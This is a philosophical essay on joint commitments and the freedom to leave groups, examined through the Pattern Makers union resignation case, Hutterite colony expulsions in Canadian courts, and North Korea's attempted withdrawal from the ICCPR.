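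Salomone-Sehr proposes that people cooperate when they coordinate their activities for a common purpose and none of them undermines another's agency, for instance by coercing or exploiting her. In an example he borrows from Bratman, Japanese troops and their British prisoners of war may share an intention to build a bridge over the River Kwai, but building it is not cooperative because of the troops' coercive power.

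This distinction weakens Gilbert's evidence, though it does not settle whether Azealia owes Bryn anything. Gilbert supports her theory with cases like José and Marta's walk, in which the partners both share an intention and cooperate. Their obligations could come from the shared intention or from the cooperation. If cooperation is the source, Azealia and the prisoners may share an intention with the people who threatened them without owing them anything, and Gilbert's examples of willing partners cannot rule this out.

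Coercion is also different from reluctance. In another of Salomone-Sehr's examples, Claude is on a climbing wall when his friend Dominique starts telling him which holds to grab. He would rather be left alone, but he follows her instructions to avoid upsetting her. Salomone-Sehr thinks that they are cooperating without sharing an intention, and that Dominique would have no right to rebuke Claude if he climbed down and politely left. Gilbert might reply that Claude expressed readiness by going along, much as Roz did when she said "Yes, indeed". But Roz answered Mark, and it is less clear that Claude has agreed to anything by reaching for a hold.

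### What being bound means for Jack

If Gilbert is right, Jack may telephone the police as soon as Carol, the burglar, has gone, without asking her first. He is still bound in the sense that his change of mind did not end the commitment. Calling the police breaks it, and Carol is in a position to say so, although it would be wrong of her to do so. In 1993 Gilbert held that a broken agreement no longer requires anything of anyone, so Jack would be free after one call. On the view she later tended towards, a breach only allows the remaining party to call the commitment off, so Carol would decide whether Jack was still bound.

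If Lefkowitz is right, Carol can quote the promise and Jack will understand her, but the promise gives him nothing to weigh against his wish to recover his watch. If Chwang is right, the promise gives him no moral reason to stay silent, though he may have others, for instance if a call would put someone in danger. Jack doesn't have to keep quiet for Carol's sake on any of these views.

The disagreement has larger consequences when what people agreed to do is not wicked. The political philosopher A. John Simmons discusses people who apparently agree to burdens such as military service when their only alternative is to emigrate. He thinks such terms are unconscionable and that these people have not really agreed to anything. Gilbert answers that people can agree even at gunpoint, so they can also agree under the threat of having to emigrate. If she is right, a conscript who agreed in this way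 has a reason to serve that his wish to stay at home cannot outweigh. If Lefkowitz is right, the government can remind him that he agreed, but it must still show why his agreement gives him a reason to serve.

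## Resigning from a union during a strike

The pattern makers of Rockford, Illinois, and Beloit, Wisconsin, belonged to a union whose constitution barred members from resigning during a strike. In 1977 some of them resigned during a strike and went back to work, and the union fined them. The dispute reached the US Supreme Court, where the justices disagreed about whether people who have started something risky together may leave it individually.

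### Ten fines

The Pattern Makers' League of North America was a national union made up of local associations. In 1976 it added League Law 13 to its constitution, barring locals from accepting resignations during a strike or when one appeared imminent. The opinions in the Supreme Court's *Pattern Makers v. NLRB* (1985) describe a strike that began on 5 May 1977, when the union's contract with several manufacturers expired. Two locals went on strike, with 43 members taking part. In early September, after the locals had rejected an offer, William Kohl sent in a letter of resignation in which he complained about the union's officers, and he returned to work the next day. Ten more members resigned and returned over the next three months, and the strike ended on 19 December with a new contract.

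The locals then told the ten that their resignations were invalid, and fined each of them roughly what he had earned during the strike. They expelled Kohl and said they would readmit him only if he paid $4,200 in "damages", plus back dues and a fee.

The employers' association, not the ten workers, complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that applies the National Labor Relations Act. The Board had to decide whether the union had broken a statute, a question an employer could raise. In Gilbert's theory, though, the employers had no standing to release anyone from the strike, because they were not party to it.

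### How the right to resign developed

The Act gives employees the right to act together and the right to refrain. It forbids unions to "restrain or coerce" employees in exercising these rights, but lets unions make their own rules about acquiring or retaining membership. In *NLRB v. Allis-Chalmers* (1967), the Supreme Court treated fines on current members who cross a picket line as a union's internal business. It rejected a literal reading of the ban, which might have prevented unions from fining anyone for crossing.

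Two years later, *Scofield v. NLRB* (1969) tied this power to the freedom to leave. The Wisconsin Motor Corporation paid half its production workers by the piece. Their union limited how much piecework pay a member could draw each day, because unions feared that employers would respond to high output by cutting the rate. It imposed fines of $50 to $100 and one-year suspensions on members who exceeded the limit. The Court upheld the fines, partly because the members were "free to leave the union and escape the rule". A fast worker who could not persuade the others to drop the limit could resign and collect the extra money. The Court noted, without objecting, that he would still benefit from the high piece rate that the others' restraint helped to protect.

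In *NLRB v. Granite State Joint Board* (1972), the Supreme Court considered 31 workers who had voted to strike. The members had also resolved that anyone who helped the employer during the strike would face a fine of up to $2,000. Two of the 31 resigned about six weeks later and the rest after six months or more, and all went back to work. The Court held, eight to one, that the union could not fine them. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that a union has no more control over a former member than over "the man in the street". He added that a long strike may bring hardship to a worker's family, or the employer may replace strikers easily, and that a member must be "free to refrain in November from the actions he endorsed in May".

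The union in that case had no written rule on resigning. It argued that its practice was to accept resignations only during ten days each year, but the lower court had found no evidence that the workers knew of this practice or had agreed to it. Gilbert's exception likewise covers only understandings that the parties shared.

But where the members have settled nothing about leaving, the Court lets each of them leave, while Gilbert's default requires the others to agree. She could answer that American union members commonly understood that they were free to resign. Even so, a right to leave the union does not obviously include a right to leave the strike. The 31 workers had voted for the strike and walked out with the others, which looks like a separate joint commitment that a worker who had never joined the union could also have made. Justice Harry Blackmun, the lone dissenter, similarly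 complained that the Court put "the formality of resignation" above what the workers had undertaken.

Formally resigning came to matter a great deal. In the Supreme Court's *Machinists v. NLRB* the following year, a union's constitution expressly forbade strikebreaking but did not restrict resignation. The Court again barred fines for work people did after resigning. It noted that the Board had found nothing unlawful in fining people for work they did before they resigned. If someone crossed the picket line on Monday and resigned on Tuesday, the union could therefore fine him for Monday's breach but not for working on Wednesday.

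### Why the League lost

None of these unions had restricted resignation in its constitution, and in 1972 the Court expressly left open what would happen if one did. League Law 13 raised that question, and the League lost five to four. Brennan and Marshall, who had sided with the resigning workers in 1972, now voted for the union. The written rule is the most obvious difference between the two cases.

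Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, asked only whether the Board's reading of the Act was reasonable. He thought it was, mainly because Congress had decided in 1947 that full union membership should be voluntary. Congress had outlawed the "closed shop", in which workers had to be union members in good standing to keep their jobs, as many did before then. A union could still get an employer to require workers to pay dues, but nobody could lose a job for refusing to join or for resigning. Powell reasoned that League Law 13 restricted this freedom for workers whose views had come to differ from their union's.

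The League replied that it had only fined workers and had not cost them their jobs. Powell was unconvinced, reasoning that a fine that takes all the pay a worker earned by working impairs his right to work. Blackmun had some reason to call this circular. The Court allowed unions to fine current members who crossed a picket line, and a fine of the same size would take just as much of their pay. Powell's argument therefore assumes that members must be free to resign, which was the point in dispute.

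The League also relied on the phrase "retention of membership". Powell read it as covering a union's power to admit and expel people, but not a power to keep them in. Blackmun thought a rule about when members may resign was plainly a rule about retaining membership. He added that the House of Representatives had wanted to guarantee the right to resign "at any time", but the Senate had refused to include this in the final Act. Justice Stevens dissented separately on these grounds alone. Powell answered that the House had probably been thinking of the closed shop, which the Act abolished anyway.

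Justice Byron White joined the majority but wrote that the statute could reasonably be read either way. He would have upheld the union's reading if the Board had adopted it.

### The promise to fellow strikers

Blackmun's dissent is mostly about the promises the strikers had made to one another. By joining or staying in the League, he argued, each member promised the others not to resign during a strike, and received the same promise in return. The strikers relied on these promises when they gave up their wages and risked their jobs, since an employer may permanently replace workers who strike over pay and conditions. A member who went back to work could share in whatever the strike won without bearing the risks, and his return would weaken the position of those still out.

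The case for requiring consent is much stronger here than in José's walk to the bank. Marta could have reached the bank alone, and nobody had told her that José needed her agreement to turn back. League Law 13 existed to assure each striker that the others would stay, so the conditions of Scanlon's Principle F are plausibly met. Bratman derives partners' obligations from principles of this kind, so he could agree with Gilbert that Kohl was not free to leave as he pleased, and the case therefore does not help us choose between their accounts.

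Strikers who rely on each other also lose more pay the longer a strike lasts. If a striker learns in September that her colleagues are leaving, she can limit her further losses, but she cannot recover the four months' pay she gave up because she trusted them.

The promise may still have had limits, even though members relied on it. They could have expected one another to stay on strike for some months without expecting anyone to lose a home. Blackmun observed in 1972 that the resigning workers had not claimed changed circumstances or undue hardship, and suggested that the Board or a state court might consider such claims. His position is closer to Roth's view that a person who leaves owes the others a good reason than to a rule that the others must always consent. League Law 13, however, made no exception for hardship.

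Blackmun also feared that one return would lead to others, and thought this had apparently happened in Rockford and Beloit. The evidence for this is weak. Ten members did follow Kohl, but they did so over three months, and each may have been responding to the rejected offer or to his own bills. The remaining 32 stayed on strike until there was a contract.

### A strike that can survive eight departures

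Suppose 40 workers are on strike, and the strike will fail if more than eight return to work. If it succeeds, every worker gets a raise worth $3,000, including those who went back, because the contract covers them all. Anyone who returns now will earn $2,000 before the strike ends. One worker, Ana, is unsure whether to go back.

| | Strike succeeds | Strike fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ana stays out | $3,000 | $0 |
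| Ana returns | $5,000 | $2,000 |

Whether the strike succeeds or fails, Ana is $2,000 better off returning to work, unless exactly eight of the others return. In that case she would be the ninth, and her return would make the strike fail, leaving her with $2,000 instead of $3,000. If *p* is the probability that exactly eight others return, her expected gain from returning is $2,000 − $3,000*p*, which is positive unless *p* is at least two thirds. She is very unlikely to be that sure. If she thinks any number of others from 0 to 15 is equally likely to return, *p* is one sixteenth, so returning gets her a certain $2,000 and reduces her expected raise by less than $190.

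The other 39 can reason the same way. If they all do, the strike collapses and each gets $2,000 instead of the $3,000 they would have had if everyone had stayed on strike. Ana would like to be free to resign during the strike while everyone else is barred from doing so. No rule can give all 40 workers that, so each has a reason at the outset to vote for a rule that bars everyone.

With a fine of $2,000 for returning, Ana can no longer gain by going back, whatever the others do, and she loses $3,000 if she turns out to be the ninth. The League's fines worked in roughly this way, since they took back what each man had earned. An employer can counter such a fine by offering strikers money to return. *Legal Aid Union Alleges Unlawful Incentives To Break Strike* (Keckley, 2026) reports a union lawyer's claim that Neighborhood Defender Services of Harlem had offered at least one striking member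 a $500 bonus for each day worked. At that rate Ana would earn another $2,000 in four days, and the fine would no longer be enough to keep her out.

The example favours closing the exit because all 40 workers have the same needs and the strike can still succeed. Suppose instead that Ana will lose her flat without the wages, which is as bad for her as losing $6,000. She is then better off returning even if she is the ninth and her return makes the strike fail. Or suppose the employer has already replaced so many strikers that the strike cannot succeed. Everyone who stays out gets nothing, and the workers who realise this first have to wait until most of the others agree. Douglas meant both kinds of change when he wrote about November and May.

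On these figures, a strike also does not need a complete ban on leaving. The group receives $136,000 in total if eight workers go back and 32 stay out, compared with $120,000 if all 40 stay out. The strikers could let the eight in greatest need go back and hold the rest to the strike. Gilbert's rule permits this, because the others can agree to release someone. League Law 13 was stricter, since it forbade the locals to accept any resignation.

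### Outvoted, silenced or kept in

A strike vote is a non-basic case in Gilbert's sense, since members accept the procedure beforehand. A member who votes against the strike and loses is still committed to it, like the opponents of Rex. The procedure also makes the commitment easier to end than it would be under Gilbert's default, which requires everyone to agree. If a simple majority of the 43 strikers could call off the strike, the 11 who went back to work needed only 11 more votes.

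An outvoted member can attack the strike at every meeting, without prefacing her criticism with "I personally", because the vote commits her to stop work, not to believe that stopping work is wise. Blackmun's case for holding members to their promise depended on their freedom to try to persuade their colleagues to end the strike, replace their leaders or even have the union removed as their representative. Federal law has protected union members' freedom of speech since 1959, as the Supreme Court mentioned in *Scofield*, although a union may adopt reasonable rules about members' responsibilities towards it.

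League Law 13 let members argue but not resign. The Court's ruling lets them resign, but Powell pointed out that those who do lose their votes for union officers and their say at meetings, while the union goes on bargaining for them. He expected this to make members reluctant to resign. Dissenters who resign are no longer subject to the union's discipline, but they are still bound by the contract it negotiates.

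It is less clear whether the members had agreed to give up the option of leaving. The union's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the League had adopted the rule by referendum. Blackmun argued that anyone who disliked it could have resigned then, and members did have about seven months between the rule taking effect and the start of the strike. But even a member who was content with the union would have had to resign before any strike began to avoid being bound by the rule during it. In Gilbert's terms, the answer depends on what members had authorised the majority to decide. A person can accept majority votes on strikes and union dues without accepting that a majority may decide whether she can quit. Powell thought membership was unlike an ordinary contract because it is a continuing relationship whose obligations change as the union makes new rules. This may be a reason to think that members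 had accepted changes to the rules, but it is also a reason to want an exit when the changes go too far.

### The law since 1985

The Board had once been divided over how far unions could restrict resignations. In an earlier case, two of its five members would have let a union delay a resignation for 30 days. That would have given the remaining strikers time to hold another vote, without giving them a veto. By 1984 a majority of the Board had concluded that every restriction was unlawful. According to a Justice Department brief, a court of appeals upheld this view after *Pattern Makers*.

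A union still may not restrict a member's freedom to resign or fine employees who are no longer members, according to the NLRB's summary of current law, *Coercion of employees (Section 8(b)(1)(A))*. The National Law Review reports that the Board's Division of Advice applied this rule to union paperwork, finding that a union may not limit resignations to the period each year when workers can cancel the deduction of dues from their pay. *Union Illegally Rejected Member's Resignation, Ruling Says* (Koo, 2026) reports that an NLRB judge ruled against a Michigan electrical workers' union in October 2026. The union had refused to let a member resign and had fined him over $6,000. He had set up as a contractor.

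During a strike, it still matters whether members resign before or after they return to work. The National Right to Work Foundation (2026), which campaigns against compulsory union membership, advised nurses facing a strike to resign first. The foundation's *Estes Park Safeway Worker Slams UFCW Union with Federal Charges* (April 2026) presents an allegation by Abraham Ireland, a supermarket worker in Colorado, that his union demanded $7,912 from him although he had resigned before working during a strike in June 2025.

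Gilbert lets the parties decide in advance how people may leave, so a group can make leaving easier than her default rule does or write that rule into its constitution. American law reverses her default and lets a union make leaving easier, but doesn't let it adopt her rule. Union members may still promise one another to stay until the end of a strike, but the union cannot fine someone who resigns and breaks that promise.

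### What a lawful leaver may still owe

The ruling does not imply that the ten workers owed their colleagues nothing. The majority decided that the Board could reasonably read a statute as forbidding the fines. White would have accepted the opposite reading too, and it would be odd if the workers' moral obligations depended on which reading the Board had chosen. Powell put the word "promise" in quotation marks to make the point that union membership does not fit the ordinary law of contract. But many promises, such as one to visit a friend in hospital, are real promises even though no court would enforce them.

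Even if Blackmun had won one more vote, his dissent would not have settled the moral question, because a union may have the legal power to fine someone who was right to leave. If Kohl had needed his wages to pay for a child's treatment, many people would think he should go back to work, whatever League Law 13 required. Gilbert would say he was right to leave but still committed, like Larry when his father was taken to hospital.

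Strikers now have a legal right to resign from the union, but they can know this and still take it for granted that a colleague will stay. The right therefore does not necessarily give them an understanding that the others may leave, though it could in a union whose members openly treat resignation as a normal choice. If a striker resigns on Monday and walks past the others to work on Tuesday, they are not allowed to fine her, but they can still ask her why she left without putting it to them first.

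## Leaving a religious colony without a share of its property

A Hutterite who leaves his colony may have no home or savings, whereas a pattern maker who resigned during the strike still had his home and any savings. Hutterites are Christians who baptise only adults, refuse to fight in wars and own their farms in common, mostly in western Canada and the northern United States. Many live and work in a colony all their lives without individually owning any of it. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide what a colony owed to members who had changed their religion.

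### Expelled from Interlake

The law professor Alvin Esau summarises the case in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes*. Some members of Interlake Colony, in Manitoba, adopted the faith of the Radio Church of God, which had grown out of an American preacher's broadcasts. The colony expelled them, and they claimed a share of its assets in proportion to their numbers. The surname Hofer appears on both sides of the case because it is common among Hutterites.

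A colony's articles of association are its written rules. Alexi's *What are the articles of association for Lakeside Colony?* quotes the Manitoba Court of Appeal's later finding that the articles of Lakeside, another colony in the province, matched Interlake's except in small details. As Esau describes Lakeside's articles, the colony exists to worship God according to Hutterite belief, and its members must belong to the Hutterite church. Anyone who stops belonging to the church must leave the colony. The members cannot dissolve the colony without the consent of their branch of the church, and if it is dissolved, the property stays with the church.

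Some Alberta colonies had similar rules, which the Federal Court of Appeal's *Reverend Joseph K. Wipf v. The Queen* (1975) quotes. Members had to hand over everything they owned when they joined and everything they inherited later. They worked without pay, in return for food, clothing, housing and care in sickness and old age. Those who left or were expelled could take nothing, not even what they had brought with them.

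The men from Interlake would have had a better claim if their colony had been a partnership, since partners normally share in what they have built. Justice Roland Ritchie, writing for the majority, conceded that the farm was prosperous but described the colony as "merely an arm of the church". No member had a right to its profits. The Court upheld the expulsions, and the men lost their claim to the colony's property because the colony held it only for members.

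Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented, arguing that religious freedom includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that a church cannot make rules that deprive its members of this freedom. A man who must give up his home and livelihood to change his faith is hardly free to change it. One can reply that the men had accepted these terms, and that people may give their property to a church permanently. Pigeon's argument implies a limit to what they may accept, because nobody can sign away the freedom to stop believing.

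The men wanted a share of the colony's property, and Gilbert's rule does not settle that dispute, because a joint commitment does not by itself determine who owns what. They already had whatever consent they needed to leave, since the colony had agreed to end their membership by expelling them, and they were not asking to remain Hutterites. But the rule does indirectly affect the terms on which members leave, because anyone whose consent is necessary can ask for something in return.

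### Free to go, with nowhere to go

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks that a group's authority over its members depends mainly on their freedom to leave. The group need not be liberal or democratic. It may have strict rules and treat men and women differently, as long as its members go along with this and can leave if they stop doing so. He recognises that this freedom would mean little if leavers had nowhere to go, so he requires a wider society that is willing to take them in. He does not require the group to make leaving easy. In his view, someone who would lose a lot by leaving may have a strong reason to stay, but she is just as free to go.

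The Interlake ruling fits this view. Nobody kept the men in the colony by force, and they could have moved elsewhere in Manitoba. A person can be free to leave even when leaving is costly, as a surgeon is free to resign from a job with a large salary. But the surgeon has been paid for past work and can live on her savings while she looks for another job, whereas a fifty-year-old Hutterite who has spent his life raising pigs for the colony may leave without enough money for one night in a hotel.

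If the colony's authority is legitimate because members are free to leave, that freedom seems to require at least that nobody holds a member back, that she has somewhere to go, and that she has enough to live on until she can support herself. Kukathas insists on the first two. Pigeon was concerned with the third, as is Will Kymlicka, a philosopher who defends rights for minority cultures. According to Halley's *Culture Constrains*, Kymlicka concludes that the Hutterites' common property conflicts with individual autonomy.

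### Which costs may a colony impose?

Leaving a close community always involves some loss, so a right to leave cannot protect a member from every loss. Brian Barry, in *Culture and Equality* (2001), distinguishes three kinds of cost. Intrinsic costs come with leaving itself, and no government could remove them. For example, a believer who leaves the only church she thinks can save her loses her assurance of salvation. Associative costs arise when other people do what they are entitled to do anyway, as when old friends stop inviting her to dinner. External costs are those the group has no right to impose, as when it gets her dismissed from a job unrelated to religion. Barry thinks the state should prevent external costs or make up for them.

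The loss of colony property is hard to classify because a colony is both a church and a business. A church may dismiss a priest who no longer believes, but the owner of a feed mill should not dismiss a worker for leaving the owner's church. The man who looks after a colony's pigs is doing both farm work and religious service. The Hutterites see his work as part of their worship, so if he leaves, they can say that he has lost a place in a religious community and not a job, while he can object that he has no property after thirty years of work.

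The colony has a good argument against paying a full share to every member who leaves. Suppose it has 60 adult members and assets of $6 million, nearly all in land and machinery. A full share would be $100,000. If ten people left, the colony would owe them $1 million and would probably have to sell land that the other 50 depended on. Members who feared this might hurry to leave before the money ran out. People who give up private property permanently need some assurance that the others will not take theirs back.

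But this does not justify sending people away with nothing. An allowance of $15,000 each would cover several months' rent and food, and would cost the colony $150,000 for the same ten people. Esau mentions that colonies sometimes make a gift to people who leave, but members cannot count on one. A fixed allowance would address most of Pigeon's concern about freedom while keeping the land in common ownership.

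Members who stay also gain from having no individual shares. In *Wipf*, the tax authorities assessed five Alberta Hutterites for 1961 to 1966 as if each had earned part of his colony's profits. The court applied *Hofer* and held that the men were entitled only to their keep, so they owed tax only on its value. The colonies could not easily defend this result and also say that each member has a share which he gives up when he leaves.

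### Members who want to stay

Lakeside Colony expelled Daniel Hofer for insubordination. Christianity Today's *Hutterites Use Courts against Dissident* (1990) reports that he had no intention of leaving his church or his faith. When he and his supporters refused to go, the colony asked a court to remove them. The court let them stay while they waited for an appeal, but kept them out of several buildings, including the dining hall.

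A right to leave is no use to someone in this position. Leslie Green, a legal philosopher, argues that minorities within a minority group have rights against that group, and that being able to leave does not replace those rights. Leaving a religion or a culture can be risky and wrenching, so telling a mistreated member that she may go does not answer her complaint. Similarly, few people would excuse a government for silencing its critics because it let them emigrate.

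The Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Hofer in 1992 on narrow grounds. The colony had argued that he had removed himself by refusing his punishment, and that three other members had removed themselves by supporting him. The colony thus treated dissent and breach as exit. The Court held that a group expelling members must follow its own rules and give them notice and a fair hearing before an unbiased tribunal. Lakeside had not given adequate notice. It then gave proper notice and expelled the same members again. Esau recounts that a Manitoba court upheld these expulsions and confirmed that the former members had no claim to a share of the colony's property, even though they had spent their whole lives there.

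These are rights to a fair procedure, and they did not protect Hofer from a majority that had already decided against him. Green's argument would support stronger rights, such as a right to criticise the leaders without losing one's home. But a religious group also has some claim to decide who belongs to it, and a court that forced the colony to keep Hofer would be forcing the other members to share a common life with him against their will.

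Even the procedural protection depended on the dispute being about more than membership. According to an extract from the litigation in Alexi's *The Lakeside Colony of Hutterian Brethren v Hofer*, the four expelled members claimed a right to stay on the land, not a share of the assets. Members of an ordinary congregation may have no such claim. iNFOnews' *Members of Ontario church cannot sue over expulsions from congregation* reports on five people whose Toronto church expelled them after they complained that it had not acted against an allegedly heretical movement. They lost their case in 2021. Under the judgment, quoted in Corporate Law and Governance's *Canada* (2021), courts may intervene in a voluntary association only to vindicate a legal right, such as a property or contract right, and membership is not automatically a contract. Common ownership makes it costly to leave a colony, but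 it also gives a dissenter who wants to stay a claim to argue in court.

### How the price of leaving affects dissent

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), examined how members' freedom to leave affects their willingness and power to complain. A believable threat to leave strengthens a complaint, because leaders have more reason to listen to people they might lose. But if leaving is easy, the members who care most about how the group is run may go first, and then nobody is left to press for improvement.

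In a colony where leavers take nothing, a threat to leave is weak, because the colony loses a worker but keeps everything he helped to build. In the example above, if ten of the 60 members leave empty-handed, the assets per member rise from $100,000 to $120,000. A majority tired of its critics may be happy to see them go. If leavers had a full right to a share, a small faction could threaten to ruin the colony unless it got its way, whether or not its demands were reasonable. A modest allowance partly avoids both problems, because the colony then loses something when members leave, but not its land.

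Departures can also weaken the critics who remain. WWRN's *Family feud lifts veil on private world of Hutterite colony* describes a conflict at Ponderosa colony between the majority Entz family and the Waldners. At least 30 people, mostly Waldners, had left since the autumn of 2001. Jonathan and Anna Waldner, who were close to retirement, were fighting to stay and said they had no choice. Their siblings and children had already left, so they had fewer allies in the colony.

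### Women and girls

Susan Moller Okin, a political philosopher, argued that a right to leave protects people least when they need it most. In many cultural and religious groups, girls receive less schooling than boys or marry young, and they learn to put their families' needs before their own. They may therefore have fewer skills for earning a living and less confidence that they could manage alone. Some also value much of their way of life and object only to their place in it. Drawing on Hirschman's point about threats, Okin added that a woman's complaints carry less weight at home if everyone knows she cannot leave.

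A colony's rules can make a woman dependent in the ways Okin described, though she was writing about many different groups and her argument doesn't show that Hutterites treat women badly. At Lakeside, only baptised men could vote. The Alberta articles require husbands, wives and children who are not members themselves to give the colony all their time and labour without pay, and allow them to stay only while they obey its rules. The same condition applies to the family of a member who has died. These relatives' right to live there comes from the member, so on the wording of the articles a wife who has not joined could lose her home because the colony has expelled her husband.

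Kukathas can accept these facts and still hold that outsiders should not reform the group, since governments that try to improve minorities have often treated them cruelly. But if a woman has no money of her own and no vote, her staying is weak evidence that she accepts the colony's authority. An allowance paid to each adult who leaves, rather than to each family, might help her more than a right to a hearing.

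### Keeping the old faith, or changing it

Under Gilbert's rule, unless a special understanding applies, a member who wants to leave a joint commitment needs everyone's agreement. Removing a member also requires everyone's agreement, including that member's, so someone who wants to stay can veto their own removal. Such a veto would have helped Daniel Hofer, but his colony's articles let a majority expel members, so he had plausibly accepted that procedure when he joined.

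The rule also protects a minority that wants to keep the group as it is. If nearly everyone wants to adopt a new creed, one member can refuse, and the old commitment stands. The rule doesn't help members who want reform. They may argue for a new creed, but a single traditionalist can block it, just as they could block a change he wanted.

Canadian courts have applied a similar rule to church property. Esau explains that unless a church's documents say otherwise, judges may treat its property as held for those who remain faithful to the original doctrine, even if only one person does. In a 1926 Alberta case, a Lutheran congregation voted 35 to 7 to move from one synod, or governing body, to another. Its constitution required unanimous consent for fundamental changes, and the judge awarded all the property to the seven who had opposed the move.

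A similar decision in Britain had far larger effects. In 1904, the House of Lords gave a tiny minority of the Free Church of Scotland about 800 churches and three universities, because the majority had departed from the original doctrine. Parliament then passed a law to divide the property between the two groups. One can accept that a majority cannot change what everyone agreed to without accepting that a few people should keep all the buildings while most of the worshippers go elsewhere.

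An Ontario court found a gentler solution in 1930 for a Baptist congregation in Hamilton. The majority had adopted an additional statement of faith and expelled members who refused to sign it. The court let the majority keep the statement but not impose it on the others, and it barred each side from expelling the other. This solution works only if the two sides can tolerate worshipping together. The members who refused to sign were in a position like that of a dissenter who may say "I personally do not believe that" and still belong to the group.

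Esau would prefer courts to presume that a church can change by majority vote, unless its founding documents forbid this. He also suggests that when a church splits, courts might divide its property in proportion to the number of people on each side. The Hutterites did something similar after the Manitoba colonies, which had all belonged to the same branch of the church, split into two groups of about the same size in the 1990s. To end the lawsuits, the leaders of both groups eventually agreed to divide the assets of the disputed colonies in this way. A colony can therefore divide without giving up common property. But each group went on living communally, so the agreement does not show that colonies could survive paying a share to everyone who left for a private life.

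### Does a right to leave conflict with Gilbert's obligations?

Gilbert says that a member needs the others' concurrence to leave without fault, and defenders of exit rights say that she does not. Whether these views conflict depends on what the right to leave means. If it means that a member does no moral wrong by leaving, Gilbert can accept it, because the obligations Gilbert describes are not moral requirements. Gilbert can also accept that nobody may hold a member back by force or have a court return her to the colony, because the standing to demand that someone stay does not include permission to compel her.

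A right to leave conflicts with Gilbert's theory if it is a power to end one's own part in the joint commitment just by announcing it, because Gilbert denies that members normally have this power. A legislature can let a woman end her legal membership with a letter, but in Gilbert's theory she would still be party to the joint commitment until the others agreed or some understanding released her.

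A colony's articles specify what happens to people who leave, but they may not settle whether members have agreed in advance that anyone may go if she leaves the property behind. A building contract that sets a penalty for finishing late does not make lateness acceptable. Similarly, if Hutterites regard baptism as a promise for life, the loss of property may be a penalty for breaking it, in which case the other members have not consented to her leaving.

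Members' reasons for leaving matter more to Gilbert than to defenders of exit rights. Suppose Ruth leaves because she can no longer pray as a Hutterite with a clear conscience, and Paul leaves because he wants to live in Winnipeg. An exit right allows both to leave without explaining why. On Gilbert's view, Ruth probably has a moral reason that justifies her leaving. Paul has only an inclination, which cannot outweigh a joint commitment, so if nothing else counts in favour of his leaving, he ought to stay until the others release him.

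This is awkward for Kukathas, though not a flat contradiction, since people often have a right to do what they ought not to do. He bases the colony's authority on its members continuing to go along with it. If Paul has packed his bags and the others still have the standing to call him back, they keep some authority over a person who no longer accepts it. Paul can ignore them, and Barry would let them refuse to speak to him afterwards. But a defender of exit rights would say that they are no longer entitled to demand anything from him.

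### Growing up in the colony

All this assumes that Ruth and Paul once committed themselves. Hutterites have clearer evidence of this than groups that count people as members from birth, because they baptise adults, and a young woman who asks for baptism openly expresses her readiness to join. Her alternatives may be poor, since she can only leave with nothing or stay and work as a non-member, but Gilbert thinks that even an agreement made under threat can bind. If her upbringing has kept her from seriously imagining another life, it is also doubtful whether she has decided in favour of this one.

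The case of people who were never baptised is less clear. They may have worked in the kitchen and eaten in the dining hall since they were small, and Gilbert allows that people can commit themselves without an explicit agreement. But a child who peels potatoes because an adult tells her to is only obeying. If she still peels them at twenty-five, her behaviour looks much the same, and it may be impossible to say when she went from obeying to being ready to commit herself. Gilbert requires common knowledge, and the other members could not reasonably claim to know that she had committed herself.

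If she is not a party, she can leave without asking anyone, but she has no veto over what the colony does and no standing as a member to hold the others to their commitment. Three young people at Lakeside who had not yet become members were in roughly this position. They supported Daniel Hofer, and the colony told them to leave without first warning them that it might. Gilbert's theory gives them little basis for objecting, unless the colony had made some other commitment to them. They could still object that Lakeside was the only home they had and that they had worked there without pay.

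## Treaties and federations that end only by common consent

When North Korea tried to withdraw from a human rights treaty in 1997, the UN Secretary-General took the view that it could not leave unless every other party agreed. Courts in the United States and Canada have likewise ruled that a state or province cannot leave the federation on its own. These positions are closer to Gilbert's default rule than American labour law is, or the articles of Hutterite colonies, which let a member leave if he leaves the colony's property behind. However, the reasons for these positions often differ from Gilbert's.

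### North Korea's letter

Governments that join the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights promise to respect rights such as free speech and a fair trial. North Korea in the World, an online reference, dates North Korea's accession to September 1981. On 21 August 1997, a UN sub-commission adopted a resolution against North Korea over its human rights record. Two days later, Foreign Minister Kim Yong Nam wrote to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan that North Korea was withdrawing from the Covenant. Elizabeth Evatt, in *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR*, calls this the first notice of withdrawal since the Covenant came into force in 1976. The Covenant had 140 parties when she wrote.

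The letter appears in the United Nations' *C.N.467.1997.TREATIES-10* (1997), a notice that Annan sent to the other parties. Kim described the withdrawal as self-defence and denied that any international rule or procedure could restrict it. He added that North Koreans already enjoyed more rights than the Covenant required and would continue to.

The UN's lawyers answered on 23 September, relying on the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out how states make and end treaties. North Korea had not joined this convention, which does not cover earlier treaties such as the Covenant of 1966. The lawyers applied its rules anyway, because most states accept them as customary international law.

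Article 54 allows a party to withdraw in two ways: as the treaty itself provides, or at any time with the consent of all the parties, after consultation with the other contracting states. The same two routes are open to parties who want to end the treaty altogether. Article 56 deals with treaties that contain no provision for ending or leaving them. A party may not withdraw from such a treaty unless

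- it is established that the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or
- the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

A state that relies on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

Article 54 matches Gilbert's default rule for both exit and rescission. The first exception in Article 56 resembles her exception for background understandings, but it requires evidence of what the parties intended. The UN's lawyers looked for that evidence in the documents and did not ask how the other parties felt about North Korea's departure. Gilbert's exception needs a similar independent check.

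The lawyers concluded that the Covenant's drafters had deliberately left out an exit clause, since they had known how to write one. Article 41 lets a government withdraw its consent to complaints by other governments. The 1965 convention on racial discrimination, the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights and an optional protocol negotiated alongside the Covenant all allow parties to leave.

They also considered whether North Korea could withdraw under Article 62 because of a fundamental change of circumstances. Article 62 requires an unforeseen change in an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must transform the obligations still to be performed. The resolution neither changed the basis of the parties' consent nor transformed their obligations. The sub-commission that adopted it was not a body of the Covenant, so North Korea was trying to leave its commitment to the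 other parties because an outsider had criticized it.

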